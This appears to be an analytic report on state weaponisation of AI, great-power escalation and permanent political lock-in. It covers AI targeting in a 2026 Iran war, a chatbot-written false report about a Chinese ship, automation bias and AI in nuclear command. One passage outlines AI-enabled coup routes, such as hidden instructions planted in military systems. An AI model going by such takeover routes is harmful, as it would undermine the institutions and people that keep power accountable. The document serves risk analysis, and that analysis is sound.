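# Government Weaponisation of AI, Great-Power Conflict and Permanent Political Lock-in

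## What the terms mean and the steps from state use of AI to permanent rule

Weaponisation of AI is a government's use of artificial intelligence to kill, spy on, threaten or coerce people, at home or abroad. The term covers both a drone that steers itself into a truck and a police computer that searches a city's phone records and gives officers a list of people to visit before a protest. Armies and police forces already use AI, and the strongest states are competing to build more capable systems. Some researchers fear that this competition could end in a catastrophic war. Others fear a ruler who no longer needs the soldiers, police and clerks whose refusal to obey has brought down governments in the past. Both fears are part of a sequence in which state use of AI leads to disaster, the disaster concentrates power in a few people, and they keep it permanently.

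### Rival states and the security dilemma

A great power is a state strong enough to fight a major war against any other state, which today chiefly means the United States, China and Russia. Each can largely ignore every state except the other two.

Escalation is the growth of a dispute into more violent forms, up to nuclear war. The time leaders have to decide matters a good deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of what very rapid AI progress would do to politics, cites Robert F. Kennedy's view that if the American government had had only twenty-four hours to decide what to do in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it would have taken a quite different and riskier course. AI can shorten the time it takes to find a target or write a report, but it does much less to change how fast people judge what they read.

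Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would hurt the attacker more than the attack would help it. The threat works only if the attacker believes the response might come. For nuclear states, that belief depends on nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use.

The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with a householder, who can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but criminals. States are more like two farmers in a valley without police. When one buys a rifle to protect against wolves, the other cannot be sure of the reason and buys two rifles in response.

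In Jervis's own example, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size inevitably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thought they were partly right but overlooked what the Germans knew well, that the British fleet could threaten German colonies and trade in any quarrel. Each side could therefore feel threatened even if neither wanted a war.

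People caught in the dilemma can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. It considers what happens if Britain builds alone, if Russia builds alone and if both build, but not if neither does. Something similar happened in the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could safely survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. In September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer took the supporters' side of the equivalent argument about AI, answering calls for a slowdown in its development by calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

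The dilemma is worse in some situations than in others. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does, and Jervis argued that cooperation is easier where defence has the advantage and where defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A fortress is clearly defensive, but a program that finds flaws in a country's own computer networks can also find them in a rival's, and the rival cannot tell which use its owner intends.

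At its worst the dilemma leads to preventive war, a war started now because a state expects to be weaker later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of missile defence. A nuclear state with an effective shield could strike first without fear of retaliation. A leading power that expected its rivals to build such a shield might therefore feel pressure to attack before they had one.

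### Catastrophe, entrenchment and lock-in

In this report, a catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or destroys the institutions of several major states. It differs from smaller disasters because it leaves little with which to help the survivors. The Second World War was a catastrophe in this sense because it destroyed the governments of several major states. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have killed many people but do not meet the definition.

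A regime is entrenched when its opponents can no longer remove it by vote, revolt or coup while present conditions last. For example, a club chairman might rewrite the rules so that only his own appointees may vote. He is then safe until he dies, the money runs out, or the members leave and found another club.

Lock-in is an event after which an important feature of the long-run future, such as who rules and by what values, is very unlikely to change, even if much else does. *what is lock in* includes the researcher Lukas Finnveden's definition, that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. A revolution could therefore remain possible after lock-in, but it would be very unlikely. The worst form is stable totalitarianism, in which a regime with total control over its population lasts for many centuries or longer.

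Writers on the subject often treat evidence for entrenchment as evidence for lock-in, but the inference is weak. A regime with a one-in-a-hundred risk of falling in any given year has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1,400. A regime that durable would survive its first fifty years about 97 per cent of the time, so seeing a dictatorship last fifty years favours the more durable kind by a factor of only 1.6. Real risks do not stay constant (they jump when a leader dies, for instance), but that hardly strengthens the inference. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948, which is good evidence that a family can entrench itself for decades but almost no evidence about whether it will still rule in the year 3000.

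Entrenchment requires a ruler to control current opponents, while lock-in requires control of the ruler's successors as well. Jervis remarked that leaders, however committed, cannot bind those who come after them. Minds change and new people take office. Predicting lock-in means predicting that AI will remove this limit, and that claim needs its own argument.

### The four steps, and how they come apart

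The sequence runs as follows.

1. A government uses AI in weapons, surveillance or coercion.
2. Competition between great powers, or an error, turns a dispute into a catastrophe.
3. The catastrophe concentrates power in a few hands.
4. The resulting regime becomes permanent.

Governments have already begun to use AI in this way, but the later steps, including the one from competition to catastrophe, are uncertain. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, written to advise donors, examines seven effects of technological rivalry, grouped under a higher risk of war, a higher risk of accidents and the spread of dangerous technologies. It finds that most of them are likely to raise catastrophic risk, though it is very uncertain how large the effects are and, for some, whether they raise or lower the risk.

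When a catastrophe concentrates power, it usually does so through emergency powers, which are powers beyond the normal legal limits that a government takes in a crisis. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes one way this could happen. A state introduces heavy surveillance for a good reason, to stop terrorists or rogue groups from using dangerous AI, and never removes it. But a catastrophe can also weaken rulers. A nuclear war would wreck the power stations and data centres that a government would need to rule through AI.

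War does not always lead to dictatorship. After the Second World War, West Germany and Japan became democracies under foreign occupation, while East Germany became a dictatorship. Britain held an election in July 1945 and voted out its wartime prime minister. A dictator can also take power without a war. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed the cooperation of many people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways this could happen without a foreign enemy, including through hidden instructions that insiders plant in military systems or a sitting leader who turns automated forces on the country's own institutions.

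The estimated probability of permanent rule depends on the number of steps leading to it. If, for illustration, state use of AI is certain and each of the three later steps has a one-in-ten chance of following from the step before, the whole sequence has a one-in-a-thousand chance. A ruler who seizes power without a war skips a step, which raises the chance to one in a hundred at the same hypothetical odds. Showing that AI is unlikely to cause a nuclear war therefore does not show that permanent rule is unlikely.

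Martin separates the two outcomes for much the same reason, rating AI-driven war as moderately plausible and high in severity, and an expansionist, stable totalitarian regime as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity. Martin acknowledges that these ratings are first impressions. The 2019 survey of researchers behind them is not much more reliable, since the median respondent rated their confidence at 2 out of 7.

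Concentrated power is not necessarily permanent. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, any account of these dangers must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Those means include elections, courts, strikes, mutinies and foreign pressure, and a regime would have to keep defeating all of them to make its power permanent.

### AI and armed forces in late 2026

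The strongest AI systems of late 2026 work for long stretches as agents, meaning they carry out tasks with many steps on their own. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical theorems that specialists had failed to prove for generations. They are not yet artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They are further still from superintelligence, which would be far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

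Military adoption of AI has been fast, and the United States publishes the most figures. Its Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps to help commanders find targets and decide what to do about them. The system had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's wider AI user base grew from roughly 80,000 people to 1.5 million in the year to May. By September, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal had more than 2 million users in a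 single week. These totals don't distinguish between an officer who asks a chatbot to tidy a memo and one who is choosing targets.

Allies have been more hesitant. NATO's own Maven system became fully operational in June, but Germany and France have not adopted it in their national forces, and TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* links their reluctance to fears of depending on an American company. In July, President Xi Jinping told China's armed forces to make more use of unmanned, intelligent technology and gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to the state news agency, quoted in Varma (2026), *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*. The speech is evidence of intent but not of what Chinese units can do.

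In Ukraine the technology is cheaper and more directly involved in killing. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a small drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres of flight. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it, and Russia flies AI-enabled drones too. The Ukrainian defence ministry counts ten times as many AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects drones to need human operators for years, since a drone that flies alone for 200 kilometres may go wrong and threaten civilians or its own side. The expert also describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it finds and identifies the target by itself. It is disputed whether this satisfies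 human control, the requirement that a person and not a machine decides on the use of force, because states disagree on what the requirement demands.

Governments have also used AI against their own populations. China's Ministry of Public Security runs systems that profile the whole population, according to RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, though other Chinese agencies have narrower tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems across political regimes, found that the features which help authoritarian rule, such as merged databases and gaps in oversight, do not correspond neatly to type of government. These features do not require advanced or even accurate AI. A state can therefore take the first step towards permanent rule with ordinary software, but this does not indicate that it is near the last step.

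### The ten cases

Ten cases bear on these steps, listed roughly in the order of events. The 2026 war with Iran, in which AI helped to choose targets and played a part in a false report about a Chinese ship, tests whether people catch a machine's mistakes during a war. The case of nuclear command concerns whether governments' pledges to keep humans in control would have much effect in a crisis. Experiments have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the roles of leaders and advisers in simulated nuclear crises to test whether the models' choices tend towards escalation. The proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by threatening sabotage raises the question of whether deterrence can work when the target is a computing project.

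Police surveillance in China is the best case for checking whether AI tightens a government's control over its people. The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over weapons and domestic surveillance helps show whether a supplier can hold a government to limits on the use of its product. South Korea's failed martial law of 2024 shows whose cooperation a seizure of power needed, and so what AI would have to replace. Germany in 1933 and some later cases help show how readily emergency powers become lasting rule. The argument that AI could make a regime permanent has to be judged more on its reasoning than on evidence, because no regime has yet lasted in the way it describes. Institutions proposed to prevent entrenchment should be judged by whether they would still work against a ruler who already controls the AI.

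## AI in the 2026 war with Iran: targeting and a false report about a Chinese ship

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. American forces used AI to find targets and, in at least one case, to write an intelligence report that turned out to be false. A person made the final decision in both uses, so the war provides some evidence of how well human judgment works as a safeguard when AI has done most of the work leading up to a decision.

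### How a target reaches the list

The main American tool was Maven, a Palantir system that brings intelligence from many sources onto one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. By 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 sources of data into its version. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications among the sources used in the Iran war.

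Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. When a user selects a target, Maven shows the aircraft and weapons within reach, compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and ranks the options. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result on video.

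A person therefore steps in at least twice, once to confirm what the object is and again to order the attack. Staff can also question a language model, which in this war was Anthropic's Claude, in ordinary English, and use it to look for patterns across thousands of detections or to suggest courses of action. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that it is less clear how officers used the system in Iran than what it can do.

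Much of the time Maven saves used to go on drudgery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps used about 20 people to match the output of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. CSIS believes Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. The exercise result doesn't show this, because it compares the two cells' output without giving an error rate for either.

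### What speed does to approval

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit after 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. These included over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that people always made the final decision to strike. Experts quoted in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* fear that this decision is becoming a formality.

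The strike counts can't settle the matter because planners usually prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance, so 1,000 strikes in a day does not mean that officers approved 1,000 targets in a day. According to press reports cited in a Rudaw opinion piece, Maven could process 5,000 targets a day after Palantir added language models, up from fewer than 100 before it had AI. At that rate it could have worked through the whole 38-day list in under three days, so the software did not limit the pace of the strikes.

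How carefully targets are checked depends largely on how many people check them. At 340 targets a day, a cell of 20 people working twelve-hour shifts has about 42 minutes of staff time for each target, while a cell of 2,000 has about 70 hours. Commanders can use the time AI saves to check targets more closely or to cut staff, and Maven's supporters like to cite the staff cuts. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. By his account, each target took between one and three weeks of an analyst's time in 2003 and about ten minutes in 2026, assuming the one person worked twelve hours every day. Palantir sells Maven, and Sankar's figure may leave out people who checked the list afterwards. But if it is even roughly right, whoever compiled the list had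 no time to investigate the targets on it.

In Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff used a system called Lavender, which held information on thousands of Palestinians, to generate targets. They reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds verifying a target before authorising a strike. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) put Lavender's error rate at 10 per cent. At 20 seconds per target, an officer would approve 180 targets in an hour, and 18 would be wrong at that error rate. The same expert thought it almost certain that Israel used Lavender or a similar system against Iran, but that is an inference. Another analyst in the article expected American officers to take longer than 20 seconds.

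### The school in Minab

In the worst known targeting error of the war, an American missile strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people. Many critics immediately blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed humans instead.

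Details that have emerged since fit both accounts. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency records that did not show the school, according to Military Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. CNN also reported that commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. On this evidence, the target came from a record that people had failed to update and was not invented by AI. A fast system then passed the record on, and other people ignored the warning that should have stopped its use.

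Armies made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens, because the CIA had marked a Yugoslav arms agency in the wrong place on the map and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. AI changes how much work goes into a target before someone strikes it. An analyst who spends a week studying a building has a fair chance of noticing a playground. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and recalled that by 2017 the posts were already hard to fill. The United States therefore sped up its targeting when it was short of people trained to check the targets.

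Some errors in the war may have had nothing to do with AI. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that the Kuwaiti government acknowledges a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, but that accounts differ on whether a Patriot missile or a fighter jet was responsible. Nobody has established that AI played a part.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

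In Ukraine, AI takes over after a person has chosen the target. The pilot of a small attack drone flies it by video link, picks out a vehicle and locks the software onto it. The software then compares each new frame of video with the one before to keep steering towards the vehicle, so the drone can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

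The pilot has at least seen the real target moments earlier, which an officer working from Maven's map may not have done. The danger is that during those 18 seconds the software may switch to a similar vehicle nearby, or a civilian may walk into view when the pilot can no longer call off the attack. Such a mistake hits one vehicle, whereas an outdated record in a targeting database can send a missile into a school, and everyone else who uses the record gets the same wrong information.

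### The report on the Chinese ship

CNN reported the war's other well-known AI error on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that had circulated across the American military that spring. It identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders had good reason to take it seriously, because one of the war's declared aims was to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

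Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* traces the false report to an analyst at Special Operations Command. The command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and the analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

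The military moved to intercept the ship. Armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the operation before anyone boarded, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

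Several people could have stopped the error sooner. The analyst was in the best position to, having the intelligence about the manifest, but either didn't compare it with the answer or did so badly. Commentators have called the error a hallucination, the usual word for a fluent but false answer from a language model, but it may have been a misreading of something real. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. In 2002 American analysts working without AI concluded that aluminium tubes bound for Iraq were centrifuge parts, when they were for rockets. Experts at the Energy Department disagreed in writing and the dispute went on for more than a year, whereas the analyst with the chatbot seems to have had nobody to disagree with.

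The standard format then made the problem worse. Officers trust formal intelligence reports partly because writing one used to take effort, and an analyst who set out the evidence line by line had a chance to notice gaps. AI can produce the format without that effort, so a well-formatted report no longer shows that anyone has examined the evidence.

A supervisor might have caught the mistake before the report went out, but it isn't known whether one read it. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which verification procedures were applied. Commanders treated the report as accurate. They may have been unable to tell that AI was involved, since officials discovered this only when they later reviewed the intelligence.

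The last check caught the mistake, but the published accounts do not explain what prompted it. Officers may always re-examine the intelligence before they board a foreign ship, in which case the check is reliable, though late. But if they did so only because someone happened to have doubts that day, the next false report may get through.

### Why people trust a machine's answer

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including evidence in front of them. It leads people to miss problems the machine did not flag and to follow wrong instructions it gave.

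The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both in a 1999 experiment. Students performed a simulated flying task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Half had only the gauges. The other half also had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended responses, and the experimenters told them that the gauges were completely reliable but the aid was not. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

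Airline pilots made the same kind of error as the students in a simulator study that Mosier and Skitka published with colleagues a year earlier. The pilots received a false engine-fire message and shut the engine down even though their other instruments showed nothing wrong.

The ship report looks like the second kind of error. The analyst had a machine's answer and, apparently, access to better evidence. A chatbot's answer may be even harder to reject than a cockpit warning, because it comes with reasons. Defense One (2026) describes research at the American business school Wharton, which found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

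Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. An experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gives some support to a related idea, that overreliance on AI depends on how much people know about it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers, giving everyone a chatbot and a short course may move many of them from slight distrust to overreliance.

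A more accurate machine does not remove the difficulty. If 99 of every 100 targets on a list are right, an officer who approves them all without looking will seldom have a reason to change the habit. On a list of 13,000 targets, that officer would approve 130 mistakes. Pressure for speed makes this worse. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that some of the older intelligence officials who spoke to CNN said AI had increased that pressure.

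Accountability seems to help. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. A named analyst who must defend each claim in a report has a reason to check the manifest.

### How close it came to war

Two descriptions of the incident are much stronger than the evidence supports. One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, wrote that the incident could have led to human extinction.

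Dozens of outlets covered the story, but nearly all were repeating CNN, whose sources were anonymous. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four of the sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed troops were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. The remark about a war came from one person. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

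The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. An official later told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification", which neither confirms nor denies the story. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate both the ship report and the Minab strike. All three hold senior posts on committees that oversee intelligence or defence and might have been able to confirm the incident themselves, but the passages of their letter quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* refer only to public reports. The agreement of four sources is still decent evidence that the operation was real, but the claim about how near it came to war rests on one source's opinion.

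Boarding a ship need not lead to war. In a close precedent from 1993, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious and the American government refused to apologise, but no fighting followed. War also did not follow in 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing Chinese citizens and leading to riots outside American diplomatic buildings in China.

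China was much weaker in the 1990s. It now has a large navy that operates far from home, and in 2026 the boarding would have taken place during another war. Even so, it would have led to war with China only if Chinese forces had been close enough to intervene or someone had died on board, and both governments had then failed to contain the quarrel. The Maritime Executive expected a significant diplomatic incident, which seems about right. The chance of war was probably below one in a hundred, though this is a judgement.

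That is less reassuring if such mistakes are common. One of CNN's sources said that AI hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Most presumably never came close to prompting a military operation. But if fifty false reports each led to an operation with a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war would be about 40 per cent. The officials in the ship case also had time to check the report again before the boarding, whereas a leader who receives a false warning of a nuclear attack may have only minutes.

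### The push for adoption and the rules on checking

The false report about the Chinese ship appeared a few months into a campaign to give everyone in the American military access to AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial language models. It started with Google's Gemini and later added versions of Grok and ChatGPT, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "AI Acceleration Strategy". The memo announcing it, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, called for giving three million military and civilian personnel access to AI models at all classification levels.

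More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that it is unclear whether the analyst in the ship case was one of them.

Rules for checking AI output have lagged behind its use. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. The Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, call for verification and real-time monitoring. But Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the principles for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the spending watchdog of the US Congress, pointed out that a memo is not a department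 instruction.

The GAO published that review in October, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives its main findings. The reviewers surveyed officials on ten AI projects out of more than 300, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, which may excuse part of this, but not knowing whether anyone will monitor a military system in use is a bad sign at any stage.

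The Pentagon's Responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Responsible AI office filled 3 of 10 jobs* (2026), and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but its officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts while they restructure the office.

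Two rules that require fairly little effort might have stopped the ship report earlier. One would require analysts to state in a report where they used AI, and the other would require a second person to check any AI-generated finding against the original evidence before a commander acts on it. Both would take time, which the acceleration strategy is meant to save.

On 20 October, the Pentagon issued new contract terms for the language models it buys. Suppliers must respond within 15 business days to a written notice that a model's output may break the rules on truthfulness or ideological neutrality, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The terms may lead to better models, but they put the duty on the supplier and do not require analysts to check an answer before sending it on. The White House memo behind the terms also exempts national security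 systems, and only encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

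## AI in nuclear command, and the pledges to keep humans in control

The best-known machine error in the history of nuclear weapons happened just after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker outside Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring Oko, a new Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches, when sirens went off and a red screen flashed the word "launch". The system then reported four more launches, and Paul Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that it gave them its highest level of confidence. Petrov's job was to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction instead.

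Petrov was right that the alarm was false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). He knew that Oko was new and barely tested, and he later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. His superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

His doubt was also statistically sound. Even if the chance of an American surprise attack was as high as one in a hundred per year, and a new warning system gave only one false alarm a year, any given alarm would be a hundred times more likely to be false than real. An alarm would be more likely real than false only if the system averaged more than a century between false alarms. The American system gave two false alarms seven months apart, in November 1979, when an exercise scenario got into its live computers, and in June 1980, when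 a chip failed.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had passed the warning on. Infobae's *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA* (2026) argues that Moscow could have launched its own missiles. His superiors could also have waited a few minutes for the ground radars, which would have detected no missiles.

### What Perimeter automates

The Soviet Union also built a system for retaliating if a real attack killed its leaders before they could order a response. The system, called Perimeter and nicknamed Dead Hand, went into service in the mid-1980s. Accounts differ on how it works and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the version that most of them share. If Perimeter detects a nuclear attack, it notifies the General Staff and waits for a response. If none comes,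 it transfers launch authority to local commanders and fires communication rockets, which broadcast the order to launch.

Perimeter therefore automates both the judgement that the leadership is gone and the transfer of its authority, but probably not the launch. The American system automates less. A person has to start the emergency message that orders an attack, and machines then transmit it to commanders in the field.

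Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made a rash launch less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he were killed could wait to see whether a warning was real. The argument is reasonable as long as the sensors never mistake something else for a nuclear explosion while the General Staff is out of contact.

Automation could also help a state threaten others. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that an opponent may doubt whether a leader would carry out a suicidal threat, but fear cannot stop a computer from doing so. They tested the idea on more than 100 British MPs and over 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes. Some participants read that humans controlled the strike and others that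 an automated system did. With the automated threat, the public was over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the MPs were about 9 per cent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*.

Most participants did not change their position. The result for MPs is also fragile. If the researchers split about 100 MPs evenly between the two versions, a gap of nine percentage points is only four or five people. Still, the experiment suggests one reason a government might want to automate a launch, or pretend that it had.

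### The minutes between warning and impact

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes, or less. Satellites need a minute or so to detect the launch, and officers need several more to assess it. An order to retaliate must then reach the missile crews before the attacking missiles land. By most estimates, a president has five to ten minutes to decide, and Ronald Reagan wrote of having six.

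Those minutes matter most to a state that plans to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land. They matter less to a state with a second-strike capability, which means it can absorb an attack and still retaliate. Submarines provide most of that capability because they are very hard to find.

### How AI could raise the risk without control of a launch

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of an AI launching missiles distracts from more realistic dangers. A government could leave the launch decision to humans and still use AI in ways that make that decision worse.

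Faulty warnings are the most obvious danger. A program that learns to recognise a nuclear missile attack needs examples, and there are no real ones. Horowitz notes that developers would have to use simulated attacks, and the program could then fail on anything the simulation left out, such as unusual sunlight. An enemy or a third party might also feed it false signals. A government that trusted the program might employ fewer watch officers, or its officers might defer to the program. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop.

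Errors can also enter long before an alarm sounds. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military networks feed into them or could. An AI-written report as wrong as the one about the Chinese ship could reach a president as a single line in a briefing on what the enemy is preparing to do.

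Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could bring about a nuclear war without launching anything, recommending a strike or being hostile. It could do so by amplifying leaders' mental blind spots, speeding up escalation spirals and overloading leaders with information during a crisis. Slovic and Lin base this argument on how people behave under such pressure.

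The evidence for the blind spots is fairly good. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. One cause is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep up with the number of victims. Another is that people judge an option partly by what they compare it with. An AI that summarised a war as a table of options, with a column for expected American losses, would encourage that comparison, though it could also add a column for foreign deaths. Whether such a table would sway a president is conjecture, since the people in the survey had no advisers and no real cities at stake.

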